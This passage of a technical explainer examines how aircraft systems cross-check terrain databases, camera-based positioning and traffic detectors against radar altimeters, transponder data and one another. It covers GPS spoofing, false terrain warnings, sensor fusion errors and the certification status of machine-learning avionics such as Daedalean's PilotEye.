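3. The monitor subtracts the height from the altitude to get the elevation of the ground below.
4. It looks up the stored elevation at the same position and subtracts that too. The remainder is the disparity, *p*.
5. It collects 50 disparities over 50 seconds, combines them into one number, *T*, and raises an alarm if *T* exceeds 96.

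The formula is

*T* = (1/σ²) × Σ *p*ᵢ², for *i* from 1 to 50,

where σ is the standard deviation of the disparity when nothing is wrong. It was 18.9 metres in the tests, almost all of it due to the map's own stated tolerance. Like the residual sum for runway corners, *T* has a chi-squared distribution under ordinary errors, here with 50 degrees of freedom. It then averages 50 and exceeds 96 only once in 10,000 times.

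Suppose the aircraft is at 620 metres and the radar altimeter reads 410 metres, so the ground must be at 210 metres. If the map gives 180 metres, the disparity is 30 metres and adds (30/18.9)², or about 2.5, to *T*. Fifty such readings add up to about 126 and raise the alarm. Fifty disparities of 10 metres would add up to only 14.

Real readings combine a constant error with random ones. A constant error of 20 metres raises the average of *T* from 50 to about 106, so the monitor would detect it more often than not. For an error of 34 metres, the chance of a miss falls to one in 10 million. Uijt de Haag and colleagues call this minimum detectable error "quite significant". It equals the height above the runway of an aircraft 650 metres from touchdown on a 3-degree path. A more accurate map, from a space shuttle radar survey, would reduce σ to 10.9 metres and the minimum detectable error to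 about 20 metres.

### Alarms over Ohio and North Carolina

The university flew the monitor on its DC-3 in August and September 2000. The aircraft made 14 approaches to the university's airport and flew 14 segments near Asheville, North Carolina, where the terrain is rougher. The team compared two maps with the same stated accuracy, one with a point about every 90 metres and the other with a point about every 900 metres.

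*T* stayed below the threshold on every approach with the finer map, but exceeded it several times with the coarser one, always over rugged ground. The researchers had compared the Asheville map with a precise aerial survey and found no faults, so they classed these alarms as false. The stated accuracy applies only to the surveyed points. The monitor interpolates between them and can miss a hill between two points 900 metres apart, so the coarser map was least reliable over rugged ground, where pilots most need it.

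Turns also caused errors. When the aircraft banks, the radar altimeter may measure the slanting distance to the ground instead of the vertical distance. At a height of 300 metres and a bank angle of 25 degrees, the slanting distance is 331 metres, so the ground seems 31 metres lower than it is.

The team reported no real map errors on these flights, so the flights provide evidence about false alarms but not about missed errors. Even the evidence about false alarms is limited, because 28 runs without an alarm support only the claim that fewer than about 11% of runs would produce a false alarm, by the 3/*n* rule.

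A monitor that measures only straight down also cannot check the terrain ahead. At 130 knots, the aircraft covers more than 3 km while the monitor collects its 50 readings, and a hill missing from the map causes no disparity until the aircraft is over it. Young, Uijt de Haag and Sayre, in *Using X-band Weather Radar Measurements to Monitor the Integrity of Digital Elevation Models*, extended the method to weather radar, which scans ahead of the aircraft.

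### Why flat ground gives little protection

The monitor measures only heights, so it can detect a horizontal error only if the terrain height differs between the aircraft's true and estimated positions. If the estimated position is wrong by a distance *d* and the ground has a slope *s* in that direction, the disparity is about *s* × *d*. On a 5% slope, the position has to be wrong by 680 metres to cause a 34-metre disparity. On a 1% slope, it has to be wrong by 3.4 km. Over a lake or a level plain, a horizontal error causes no disparity.

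Campbell, Uijt de Haag and colleagues (2003), in *The Application of LiDAR to Synthetic Vision System Integrity*, acknowledge that the radar altimeter version improved protection against vertical errors but not significantly against horizontal ones. They instead tested a scanning laser with data from flights over Reno, Nevada. Over smooth ground, they set σ to 20 centimetres. When they shifted the aircraft's position up by 1 metre, *T* rose above 1,000 and stayed there. When they shifted it 2 metres east, *T* exceeded the threshold only part of the time.

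Over the suburbs, the researchers had to raise σ to 4 metres to keep buildings from setting off alarms. This made the laser-based monitor 20 times less sensitive. Fog, cloud, rain and snow also weaken laser light, so this version depends more on the weather than one that uses a radar altimeter.

### Finding the position from the terrain

The subtraction that the Ohio monitor uses to test the map can also locate the aircraft. Terrain-aided navigation assumes that the map, rather than the position, is correct and searches for the position that best fits the measured heights. *Terrain-Aided Navigation Without Raycasting* (2025) traces the method to TERCOM, a system from the 1950s.

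One terrain height is not enough to check an aircraft's position, because every point on a contour line has the same elevation (*Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration*, 2024). The system needs a series of heights and the aircraft's movement between them. Over varied ground, only a few paths on the map will fit the series, but over a plain thousands will.

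Terrain-aided navigation can take its altitude from air pressure instead of a satellite receiver, which removes one shared cause of failure. A wrong pressure setting then shifts every measured elevation by the same amount. Comparing changes in height between readings cancels that shift, but it would also hide a constant height error in the map, so Uijt de Haag and colleagues compared absolute heights.

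*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) tested a related method, which matches slopes in a height map, on small drones. On three flights of 495 to 939 metres, it reduced the typical position error from 8, 36 and 31 metres with motion tracking alone to 5, 13 and 10 metres. On one flight, the researchers deliberately started the system 32 metres from its true position, and it had corrected the error by the end. An airliner covers these distances in a few seconds, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the method would be on one.

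A mismatch between the aircraft's estimated position and the terrain database does not show which one is wrong. A system that uses the terrain to correct its position therefore cannot use the same comparison to check the database, and needs another position source, such as a radio beacon or a camera.

### Cameras that match the ground to a map

Daedalean's camera system is a learned function that can supply such a position. In an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, described a flight with the avionics maker Moog. Moog's Bell OH-58 helicopter flew a closed circuit of 70 nautical miles (130 km) at low altitude without a satellite signal, using only terrain features to determine its position. The flight is evidence that the method can work over that distance, but Gouverneur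 gave no position errors, so it does not show how much a comparator could rely on the method.

Daedalean's 2022 roadmap describes a system that uses a downward-facing fisheye camera to track the aircraft's movement from image to image. Small errors accumulate, so the system also recognises landmarks from a database of processed satellite images. It can also reconstruct the terrain in three dimensions by updating an existing terrain database with the camera's images.

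Updating the map in this way makes it more current but removes it as an independent check. If the network misjudges a slope and the system writes the result into the map, the map will contain the same error, and comparing the two will no longer reveal it. A designer who wants to compare them must keep an unmodified copy of the database. The comparison would also work best in low flight, because Daedalean puts the camera's terrain error at 8% of the height above ground, which is 24 metres at a height of 300 metres and 80 metres at 1,000 metres.

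For positioning, the roadmap proposes fusing the cameras with satellite navigation into one estimate rather than comparing two. Another possibility is a comparator that looks up the terrain height at the position estimated from the cameras and uses the Ohio formula to test it against the radar altimeter. This pairing would be attractive because the radar altimeter needs neither light nor a satellite signal, but over flat ground it would have the same weakness as the original monitor.

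Newer designs use different kinds of map:

- **Reference images.** Unmanned Systems Technology's *Vision Based Navigation Tested in GNSS Denied Conditions* (2026) reports that a module called NAVAI navigated precisely at 16,000 metres on an unmanned aircraft by comparing camera images with stored ones. *NGPS* (2026) uses learned matching to satellite images, which its developers tested on a six-rotor drone.
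- **Geometry.** *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches the geometric structure of a city and needs neither stored photographs nor a compass heading. Snow or autumn leaves should therefore affect it less.
- **Labelled objects.** *SASGeo* (2026) proposes matching types of surface and object, and taking into account the age of the map. It can also withhold a position if the evidence is ambiguous. So far its developers have tested only the matching principle, on synthetic data.

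The option to withhold a position matters for integrity, because two similar road junctions can both fit the image well. But all these designs still need a camera view of the ground, so they cannot use the stored map in fog.

### Landing sites and obstacles

If an aircraft loses an engine, a neural network can search the camera image for open fields where the pilot could land. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean's version, which looks for a large enough area without trees or other obstacles, was less mature than the company's runway guidance.

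Elevation data would be a natural check, since slope is hard to judge from a camera image. *Visual Environment Assessment for Safe Autonomous Quadrotor Landing* (2023) describes an earlier drone design that chose candidate landing sites from a stored elevation map and then used a network to examine the images. The paper criticises such designs because they depend on elevation data that has to be collected beforehand and may be out of date, and its own method does not use an elevation map.

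The map can rule out a field with a 15% slope that looks level from above, but it does not show cattle, a new fence or a power line. If the network wrongly reports that the field is clear, checking the map will not reveal the error. A designer can therefore claim the map as a second channel for slope, but not for obstacles. With points 90 metres apart, the map may also miss a ditch that crosses the landing site.

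Obstacle databases could cover some of this gap. Daedalean's roadmap proposes a function that recognises masts and wires, partly from prior knowledge of where wires might be, and stores them in a database. That knowledge would help find a wire too thin to see, but a network that relies on it cannot independently check the same database.

### Training labels from the same map

A less obvious link between the network and the database can arise during training. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 aerial images labelled as safe or unsafe for landing. Labelling them by hand is slow, so a program looks up each location in a terrain database and labels it safe if the slope is below 5%. The database has only one point every 90 metres, so it misses narrow ditches, and the network learns to accept fields that contain them. In flight, a comparator checks the network's choice against the same database,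 so it doesn't detect the error.

Testing would not reveal the problem if the test labels came from the same program. The network would score well for repeating the map's mistakes, and the measured correlation between its errors and the map's would be meaningless, because the researchers would have no independent record of when either was wrong. They could solve this by surveying a sample of sites on the ground or with a separate laser scan.

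Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the Reno experiment was circular, because they built the map from the same laser recording that supplied the measured profile. Over smooth ground the map and the profile differed by only 14 centimetres, but an error in the laser's calibration would have shifted both equally. The experiment is still a fair test of how the monitor responds to an artificial shift in position, since the researchers added that shift to only one side of the comparison.

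### Spoofed positions and false terrain warnings

A shared satellite receiver can cause the same kind of false agreement. Airlines now deal with interference with satellite signals every day. Jamming drowns out the weak signals with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, and the receiver calculates a false position that may look normal. Most of the interference comes from military forces trying to stop drones and missiles.

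IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts losses of the GPS signal in recorded flight data in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). Losses rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56 in 2024 and a provisional 57 in 2025. These figures do not count spoofing separately. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, citing The Telegraph, reports 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. The jump after 2023 is clear, although single days are a rough guide to a trend.

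GPS disruption also affects countries far from the fighting. In November 2026, probable jamming over the Netherlands disrupted GPS on about fifty aircraft for twenty minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported problems and landed safely using other navigation systems.

Spoofing can trigger false terrain warnings even when the stored map is correct. In March 2024, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 777 received an alert to pull up over Pakistan while flying at 32,000 feet, higher than any mountain, as Tong and Churchill (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Thierry Oriol, a French 777 pilot quoted in Dawn, explained that the system compares false coordinates and altitudes with its stored maps and calculates that the aircraft is about to hit something. On one departure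 from Beirut, the aircraft's systems placed it at 10,000 feet in the Alps.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the aircraft is approaching a mountain but the false position is over the sea, the system may give no warning. IATA lists both false and missing "Pull up" calls among the possible effects.

GPS spoofing can leave an aircraft's ground proximity warning system faulty even after the true signal returns. An industry workgroup on GPS spoofing called this its greatest safety concern in a 2024 report available from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. After one false warning in 2025, the aircraft stayed on the ground for a week, according to RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025).

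Repeated false warnings on a route also weaken the fallback, which is the crew's immediate climb, because the crew may hesitate at the next warning. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, CNN, 2026) cites a commercial pilot who says that crews sometimes switch off the terrain alerts to silence them. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, worries that pilots will stop trusting the system.

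### Would the Ohio monitor detect spoofing?

The monitor takes both its altitude and its map position from the satellite receiver. If a spoofed signal made the altitude wrong by 500 metres, a single reading would add about 700 to *T*, enough to trigger the alarm. The alarm would wrongly indicate an error in the map.

A purely horizontal shift is harder to detect. If the false position is 5 km away on a plain where heights vary by less than 10 metres, the shift adds at most 14 to the average of *T*, which stays far below 96. Radar altimeters on civil aircraft typically work only up to about 2,500 feet above the ground, so the monitor could not have checked the warning over Pakistan.

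The lack of a radar altimeter echo could justify a message that the aircraft's position is doubtful, but it hardly justifies cancelling a terrain warning. Even if the ground below is far away, TAWS warns about terrain ahead, and an aircraft flying towards a cliff may have a deep valley below it. The echo may also be missing because the radar altimeter has failed.

### Keeping one channel free of the receiver

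A camera that searches for landmarks only near the position given by the satellite receiver still depends on that receiver, as the runway detector did. Over repetitive farmland, a spoofed position could lead it to a false match. Starting the search from a position given by inertial sensors avoids this, as long as the satellite receiver did not correct those sensors after the spoofing began.

A landing design from Safran and researchers in Toulouse, described by Inside GNSS, separates the sources more strictly. One branch calculates the position from satellite signals and the other from camera images of landmarks at the runway. Both branches still share an inertial unit and a barometric altimeter, and the landmark coordinates come from published aeronautical data.

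The design switches to the camera branch when the satellite service is declared unavailable. This works for jamming, but a spoofed signal can make the service appear available. Unless the receiver detects the spoofing, the system would keep using the false position while the camera branch calculated a better one. Comparing the two branches continuously would reveal a large difference, but it would also cause extra alarms when the camera is wrong.

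This arrangement can still fail in bad weather. On 25 December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny and reported "pull up" warnings. Fog made it difficult to land using ground beacons, and a visible-light camera would have been of little use in it. The crew gave up after two attempts, and the aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. Russia's president said that Russian air-defence missiles had caused the crash. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that with working satellite navigation the aircraft would very likely have landed an hour earlier.

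Faragher recommends filters that reject sudden jumps in position and time, warning systems that do not retain spoofed data, and eventually aircraft designs that can isolate the GPS receiver from everything else. A jump filter would not stop a spoofer that moves the position slowly.

IATA also wants air traffic control to provide a terrain check from the ground. A ground computer compares each aircraft's transmitted pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The pressure altitude does not depend on satellites, but the computer also needs the aircraft's position to select the right minimum. If that position comes from the aircraft's own GPS broadcast instead of from radar, spoofing can cause errors in the ground check as well.

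## Detecting other aircraft with cameras, transponder signals and radar

Channels that detect traffic routinely disagree, because the number of nearby aircraft isn't known in advance and each kind of sensor misses some of them even when it works perfectly. A comparator that blocked every disputed output would therefore block many correct warnings. Runway detection is different because every approach ends at a runway, so two working channels should agree about where it is.

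Most larger aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to signals from ground radar and other aircraft. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners sends such signals and calculates the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. An aircraft with ADS-B also broadcasts its own position, which it gets from satellite navigation. EASA explains that TCAS was too heavy and expensive for small private aircraft, whose pilots have historically relied on seeing one another in uncontrolled airspace.

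| Channel | Measures well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | Direction | Aircraft in cloud, darkness or glare, or too small in the image |
| ADS-B receiver | Position and altitude, if the broadcast is correct | Aircraft that broadcast nothing |
| TCAS | Distance | Aircraft without a working transponder |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, by day or night | Aircraft that reflect little or fly close to the ground |

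Even in clear air, one channel's failure to detect an aircraft is weak evidence that another channel's report is false. Suppose one ADS-B report in 1,000 describes an aircraft that isn't there, and the camera finds 95% of real aircraft at the reported distance. If the camera finds nothing, the probability that the report is false rises to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2%. A comparator that blocked such reports would remove about 50 real aircraft from the display for every false one. If the reported position is inside a cloud, the camera would find nothing whether or not the aircraft was there, so the lack of a detection isn't evidence that the report is false.

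### Daedalean's traffic detector

Cima and colleagues use Daedalean's visual traffic detector as their main example. It has one or more cameras and works in these steps:

1. Conventional software masks the parts of each 12-megapixel image that show the aircraft itself, adjusts the colours and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
2. A neural network draws a box around each aircraft it finds in a tile. It also estimates the probability that the object is a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter, a drone or nothing at all.
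3. Conventional software allows for the aircraft's own movement and joins the detections from successive images into tracks. A single detection starts a tentative track, which the system outputs only after further detections confirm it.
4. If the network misses the object in some images, the software extrapolates the track for a while and marks it as extrapolated. It deletes the track if no new detections arrive.
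5. About once a second, the system outputs each confirmed track with its position, size, time to collision and uncertainties.

The network processes only single images because the developers wanted to keep the learned part small. Conventional software handles movement over time, which makes the safety analysis easier.

Tracking removes many isolated errors, such as a reflection that looks like an aircraft in one image, but not errors that recur in every image. Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently identified traffic cones as helicopters, and a tracker could confirm a cone as readily as a real helicopter. A network can also repeatedly miss an aircraft, for instance while a dark one flies past a dark forest.

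Other aircraft can look very small in the camera image. PilotEye, the version of the detector for fixed-wing aircraft, has a forward camera with a 60-degree field of view, according to Aerospace Testing International. If its image is 4,290 pixels wide, the focal length is about 3,700 pixels. At 3 km, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is then about 14 pixels wide, but its fuselage, seen head-on, is only one or two. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots each close that distance in 24 seconds.

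### Knowing where the camera cannot see

Cima and colleagues propose several checks for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest compare the altitude, speed, location and time of day with the conditions the developers planned for. The detector is meant for use in good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. Other checks measure the brightness and contrast of the image, and a learned check could look for differences that these measures miss.

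Checking each part of the image separately is especially useful for detecting traffic, because the sun may blind the camera in one corner while the image's average brightness stays normal. Once the check identifies that corner, the system can treat the lack of a detection there as missing information instead of evidence of empty sky. The check has to use the original image, because brightening a dark image does not restore details the camera failed to record.

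None of these checks can guarantee that a region is empty. A black helicopter in front of a dark hillside may be invisible even where the image has normal brightness and plenty of contrast.

### Missed traffic and false traffic

The detector supplements existing traffic systems. In the design that Cima and colleagues describe, the aircraft's detect-and-avoid system merges the camera tracks with traffic data from other sources, such as TCAS. The cockpit display uses different symbols for camera and TCAS traffic so that the pilot can tell them apart.

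Their hazard analysis covers both a detector that advises a pilot and one that provides detections to an autonomous aircraft. In the table, "threat" means another aircraft that may be on a collision course.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detector stops with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Detector stops with a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
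| Detector stops without a warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detector stops without a warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Traffic information is wrong and the system detects it | Minor | Hazardous |
| Traffic information is wrong and nothing detects it, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Traffic information is wrong and nothing detects it, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

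False traffic is serious for an autonomous aircraft because the aircraft may dive to avoid it while close to the ground. A pilot can usually handle false traffic more easily, because the detector can send the display a magnified thumbnail of each object, and a picture of a cloud shows the pilot at once that the detection was wrong. The detector has no such picture of an aircraft that the network missed, and Cima and colleagues acknowledge that a missing detection may be harder to explain than a detection.

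The classifications in the advisory column depend on pilots looking for traffic as carefully as they would without the detector. If pilots rely on the display and look outside less often, they become a less reliable backup when the detector misses an aircraft.

AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025) reports that Daedalean was seeking assurance level C for PilotEye and for Ailumina Vista, the helicopter version. The allocation table for large aeroplanes, however, requires level B for a hazardous failure unless two independent members at level C together protect against it. EASA and Daedalean have kept their allocation confidential. The rules for light aeroplanes set lower levels for the same class of failure, which may partly explain the choice of level C for PilotEye. The certification project may also have classed the failure as major because the pilot remains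 responsible for avoiding other aircraft.

### What "act if either reports" can achieve

Traffic warnings, like stall warnings, suit the rule "act if either reports". Suppose that in 1,000 encounters where another aircraft comes close enough to need a warning, the camera misses 100 aircraft and the transponder receiver misses the 200 that have no transponder. In this example, the camera also raises 10 false alerts per 100 flight hours, and the receiver raises one.

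If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of the aircraft. But aircraft without transponders are often gliders and other small aircraft, which are also hard to see. Suppose the camera misses 5% of the 800 aircraft with transponders and 30% of the 200 without. It still misses 40 + 60, or 100, of the 1,000. The receiver finds all of the first group and none of the second, so both channels miss the same 60 aircraft, or 6%.

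| | Camera alone | Receiver alone | Either, independent misses | Either, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed aircraft per 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| False alerts per 100 hours | 10 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

These figures give an error correlation of 0.33, slightly below the 0.40 calculated earlier for a camera and lidar from Cao and colleagues' road data. The combination is still better than either channel alone, but the improvement is very uneven. Every aircraft with a transponder triggers a warning. The receiver cannot detect the other 200, and the camera misses 30% of them.

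The background explains part of that 30%. If half of the aircraft without transponders appear against clear sky and the camera misses 5% of them, it must miss 55% of those that appear against fields, houses or trees. The pilot is likely to have trouble seeing the same aircraft. If two aircraft are on a collision course at constant speed, each also stays in the same direction from the other, so no sideways movement draws the pilot's attention.

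A radar could find some of the 60 aircraft that both channels miss. If it missed 10% of aircraft independently of the other channels, six would remain. However, a glass-fibre glider reflects radar weakly, and ground echoes can obscure a low aircraft much as houses and trees do in a camera image. If the radar missed 40% of the 60 for these reasons, 24 would remain.

The drawback of the rule is false alerts. If a real encounter occurs once in ten flight hours, 100 hours produce about 9 correct alerts and 11 false ones, and pilots may start to ignore the alerts. Requiring both channels to agree would remove nearly all the false alerts, but the system would miss 240 of the 1,000 aircraft.

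A designer of an advisory system can accept extra false alerts to reduce misses, particularly if the pilot can check each alert with an enlarged picture. This compromise is harder to make for an autonomous aircraft, for which Cima and colleagues class both false traffic and an undetected loss of traffic alerts during a threat as catastrophic. The designer could let a report from either channel start a gentle, early turn, but require stronger evidence before a steep descent.

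### Merging tracks from several sensors

If a camera, a transponder receiver and a radar all detect the same aircraft, the display should show one aircraft and not three. DO-365, a standard from the US organisation RTCA, covers detect-and-avoid systems for unmanned aircraft. Cima and colleagues cite one of its appendices for a system that fuses tracks from radar, ADS-B and active surveillance, which questions transponders as TCAS does. Fusion of this kind usually works as follows:

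1. Each sensor's software builds its own tracks, with a position, a velocity and an uncertainty for each.
2. The fusion software moves all the tracks forward to the same moment. Without this step, a one-second-old position could be more than 100 metres out of date.
3. It matches ADS-B and transponder tracks by the identity code that both carry. Camera and radar tracks have no code, so it compares their positions and velocities with those of the other tracks.
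4. It pairs tracks whose differences are small enough for ordinary measurement errors to explain, and chooses the set of pairs that fits best overall.
5. It combines each pair into one track, giving more weight to the more precise measurement. A track without a partner stays on the list, so an aircraft that only one sensor has found can still cause an alert.

For a single coordinate, the software can compare two tracks by calculating

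*d*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two measured positions and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. A threshold of 6.6 accepts 99% of pairs that belong to the same aircraft, if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

Suppose both standard deviations are 100 metres. The software then accepts any pair up to about 364 metres apart. If one sensor is right and the other is wrong by 300 metres, the software merges the tracks and puts the aircraft halfway between them, 150 metres from its true position. It also calculates a standard deviation of 100/√2, or about 71 metres, so the merged position appears more certain than either original. Keeping the tracks separate would preserve the 300-metre difference, which another part of the system could use to detect the fault.

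Fusion can also cause the display to omit an aircraft. As with runways of different widths, a single camera may not distinguish a small, near aircraft from a large, distant one. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan at 1.5 km looks as wide as an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan at 4.9 km. If both are in nearly the same direction and only the airliner has a transponder, the software may pair the camera's track of the light aircraft with the airliner's transponder track. The display then shows one aircraft 4.9 km away and omits the one at 1.5 km. Tracking how quickly the image grows could reveal the mistake, since a nearby aircraft's image usually grows faster, but a few pixels give only a rough measurement. Showing the camera and transponder tracks separately would keep both aircraft on the display, but would show many other aircraft twice.

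The calculation of uncertainty depends on the independence of the errors. If two sensors have the same standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of their measurements has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2).

If σ is 100 metres and ρ is 0.8, this is 95 metres, but software that assumes independence would calculate 71 metres. Cima and colleagues point out that filtering and fusion techniques usually require known error statistics and no systematic errors. A learned function's clustered errors violate these requirements.

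ADS-B and TCAS can share an altitude error because, although they measure horizontal position differently, both can receive altitude from the same equipment in the other aircraft. If that equipment reports an altitude 500 feet too high, both channels give the same wrong value, and averaging them does not reduce the error. At a distance of 3 km, the error is equivalent to an angle of almost 3 degrees, which a camera could easily detect. The direction measured by the camera is therefore most useful if the software checks it against the transponder altitude before merging the two.

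### Flight tests with combined sensors

Companies have flown such combinations but have published few numbers that would help to assess them. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri in 2025 that its traffic detector already combined camera tracks with ADS-B and FLARM, a system that gliders and light aircraft use to broadcast their positions to one another. The company had also begun work on infrared sensors for low light. It used the traffic detector on its navigation flight with Moog's helicopter, but the interview gives no detection rates.

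Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes 2026 tests of two versions of a detect-and-avoid system for drones. One version has an ADS-B receiver, and the other adds a radar to find aircraft that don't broadcast. On a six-rotor drone, the system tracked other aircraft, predicted their paths and calculated avoidance commands for the autopilot. Vigilant Aerospace plans to move the tests to a larger fixed-wing drone. The company reports that the software can detect and track aircraft with both kinds of sensor, but gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for either version.

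To support a claim that the combined system misses fewer than 2% of aircraft, testers would need about 150 independent encounters without a miss, by the 3/*n* rule. To support the same claim for small aircraft without transponders against a cluttered background, they would need a separate set of 150. Repeated passes by one cooperative test aircraft over the same airfield would not provide this evidence.

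### Whether the camera detector received approval

Avidyne, the American avionics company that developed PilotEye with Daedalean, applied for FAA approval in December 2021, with EASA validating the work concurrently, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. Daedalean originally planned level C certification for 2023, but Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date. By mid-2025, the company was aiming for the end of that year.

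AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the regulators had completed two of the project's four planned audits, with a third under way in summer 2025. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said that an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

There is no sign that this happened. EASA described its work on AI to other aviation authorities in September 2026 without mentioning an approved traffic detector. In the same month, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) named PilotEye among the AI products that companies were bringing to private aviation, but reported no approval. An approval could have gone unmentioned, though the first of this kind would probably have attracted attention. During the project, Daedalean was also sold to Destinus (2026), which makes unmanned aircraft.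 Destinus completed the purchase in January and said that work for civil aviation would continue.

Embraer's runway-overrun warning system, a different learned function, was approved first. It calculates during the landing whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway and warns the pilots, who decide whether to climb away or brake harder. ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, issued special rules for it in December 2025 and explained that it uses small neural networks whose weights stay fixed. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that EASA approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, after Brazil had certified it.

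The approval is a weak precedent for a camera detector, because engineers have no conventional calculation for camera images to compare with the detector's output. The overrun system works with quantities such as speed, weight, flap setting and runway condition, so engineers can compare its output with a conventional calculation of the stopping distance.

PilotEye would also leave the decision to the pilot. Hughes reports that the system can show the traffic it detects on a standard cockpit display and let the pilot enlarge the image on an iPad. The certification application was for level C, but PilotEye has no certificate, so level C remains a target.

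Soudain also expected the safety assessment to continue after the detector entered service. Each passing aircraft with ADS-B could provide a test, because its broadcast position shows where the camera should have found it. Records of these encounters would quickly reveal a camera that performs badly in haze or low sun. They would reveal much less about gliders without transponders, because an aircraft that both channels miss appears in neither record. To measure those misses, Daedalean or the operators would need another source of position data, such as a ground radar or staged flights with a glider whose position they record separately.
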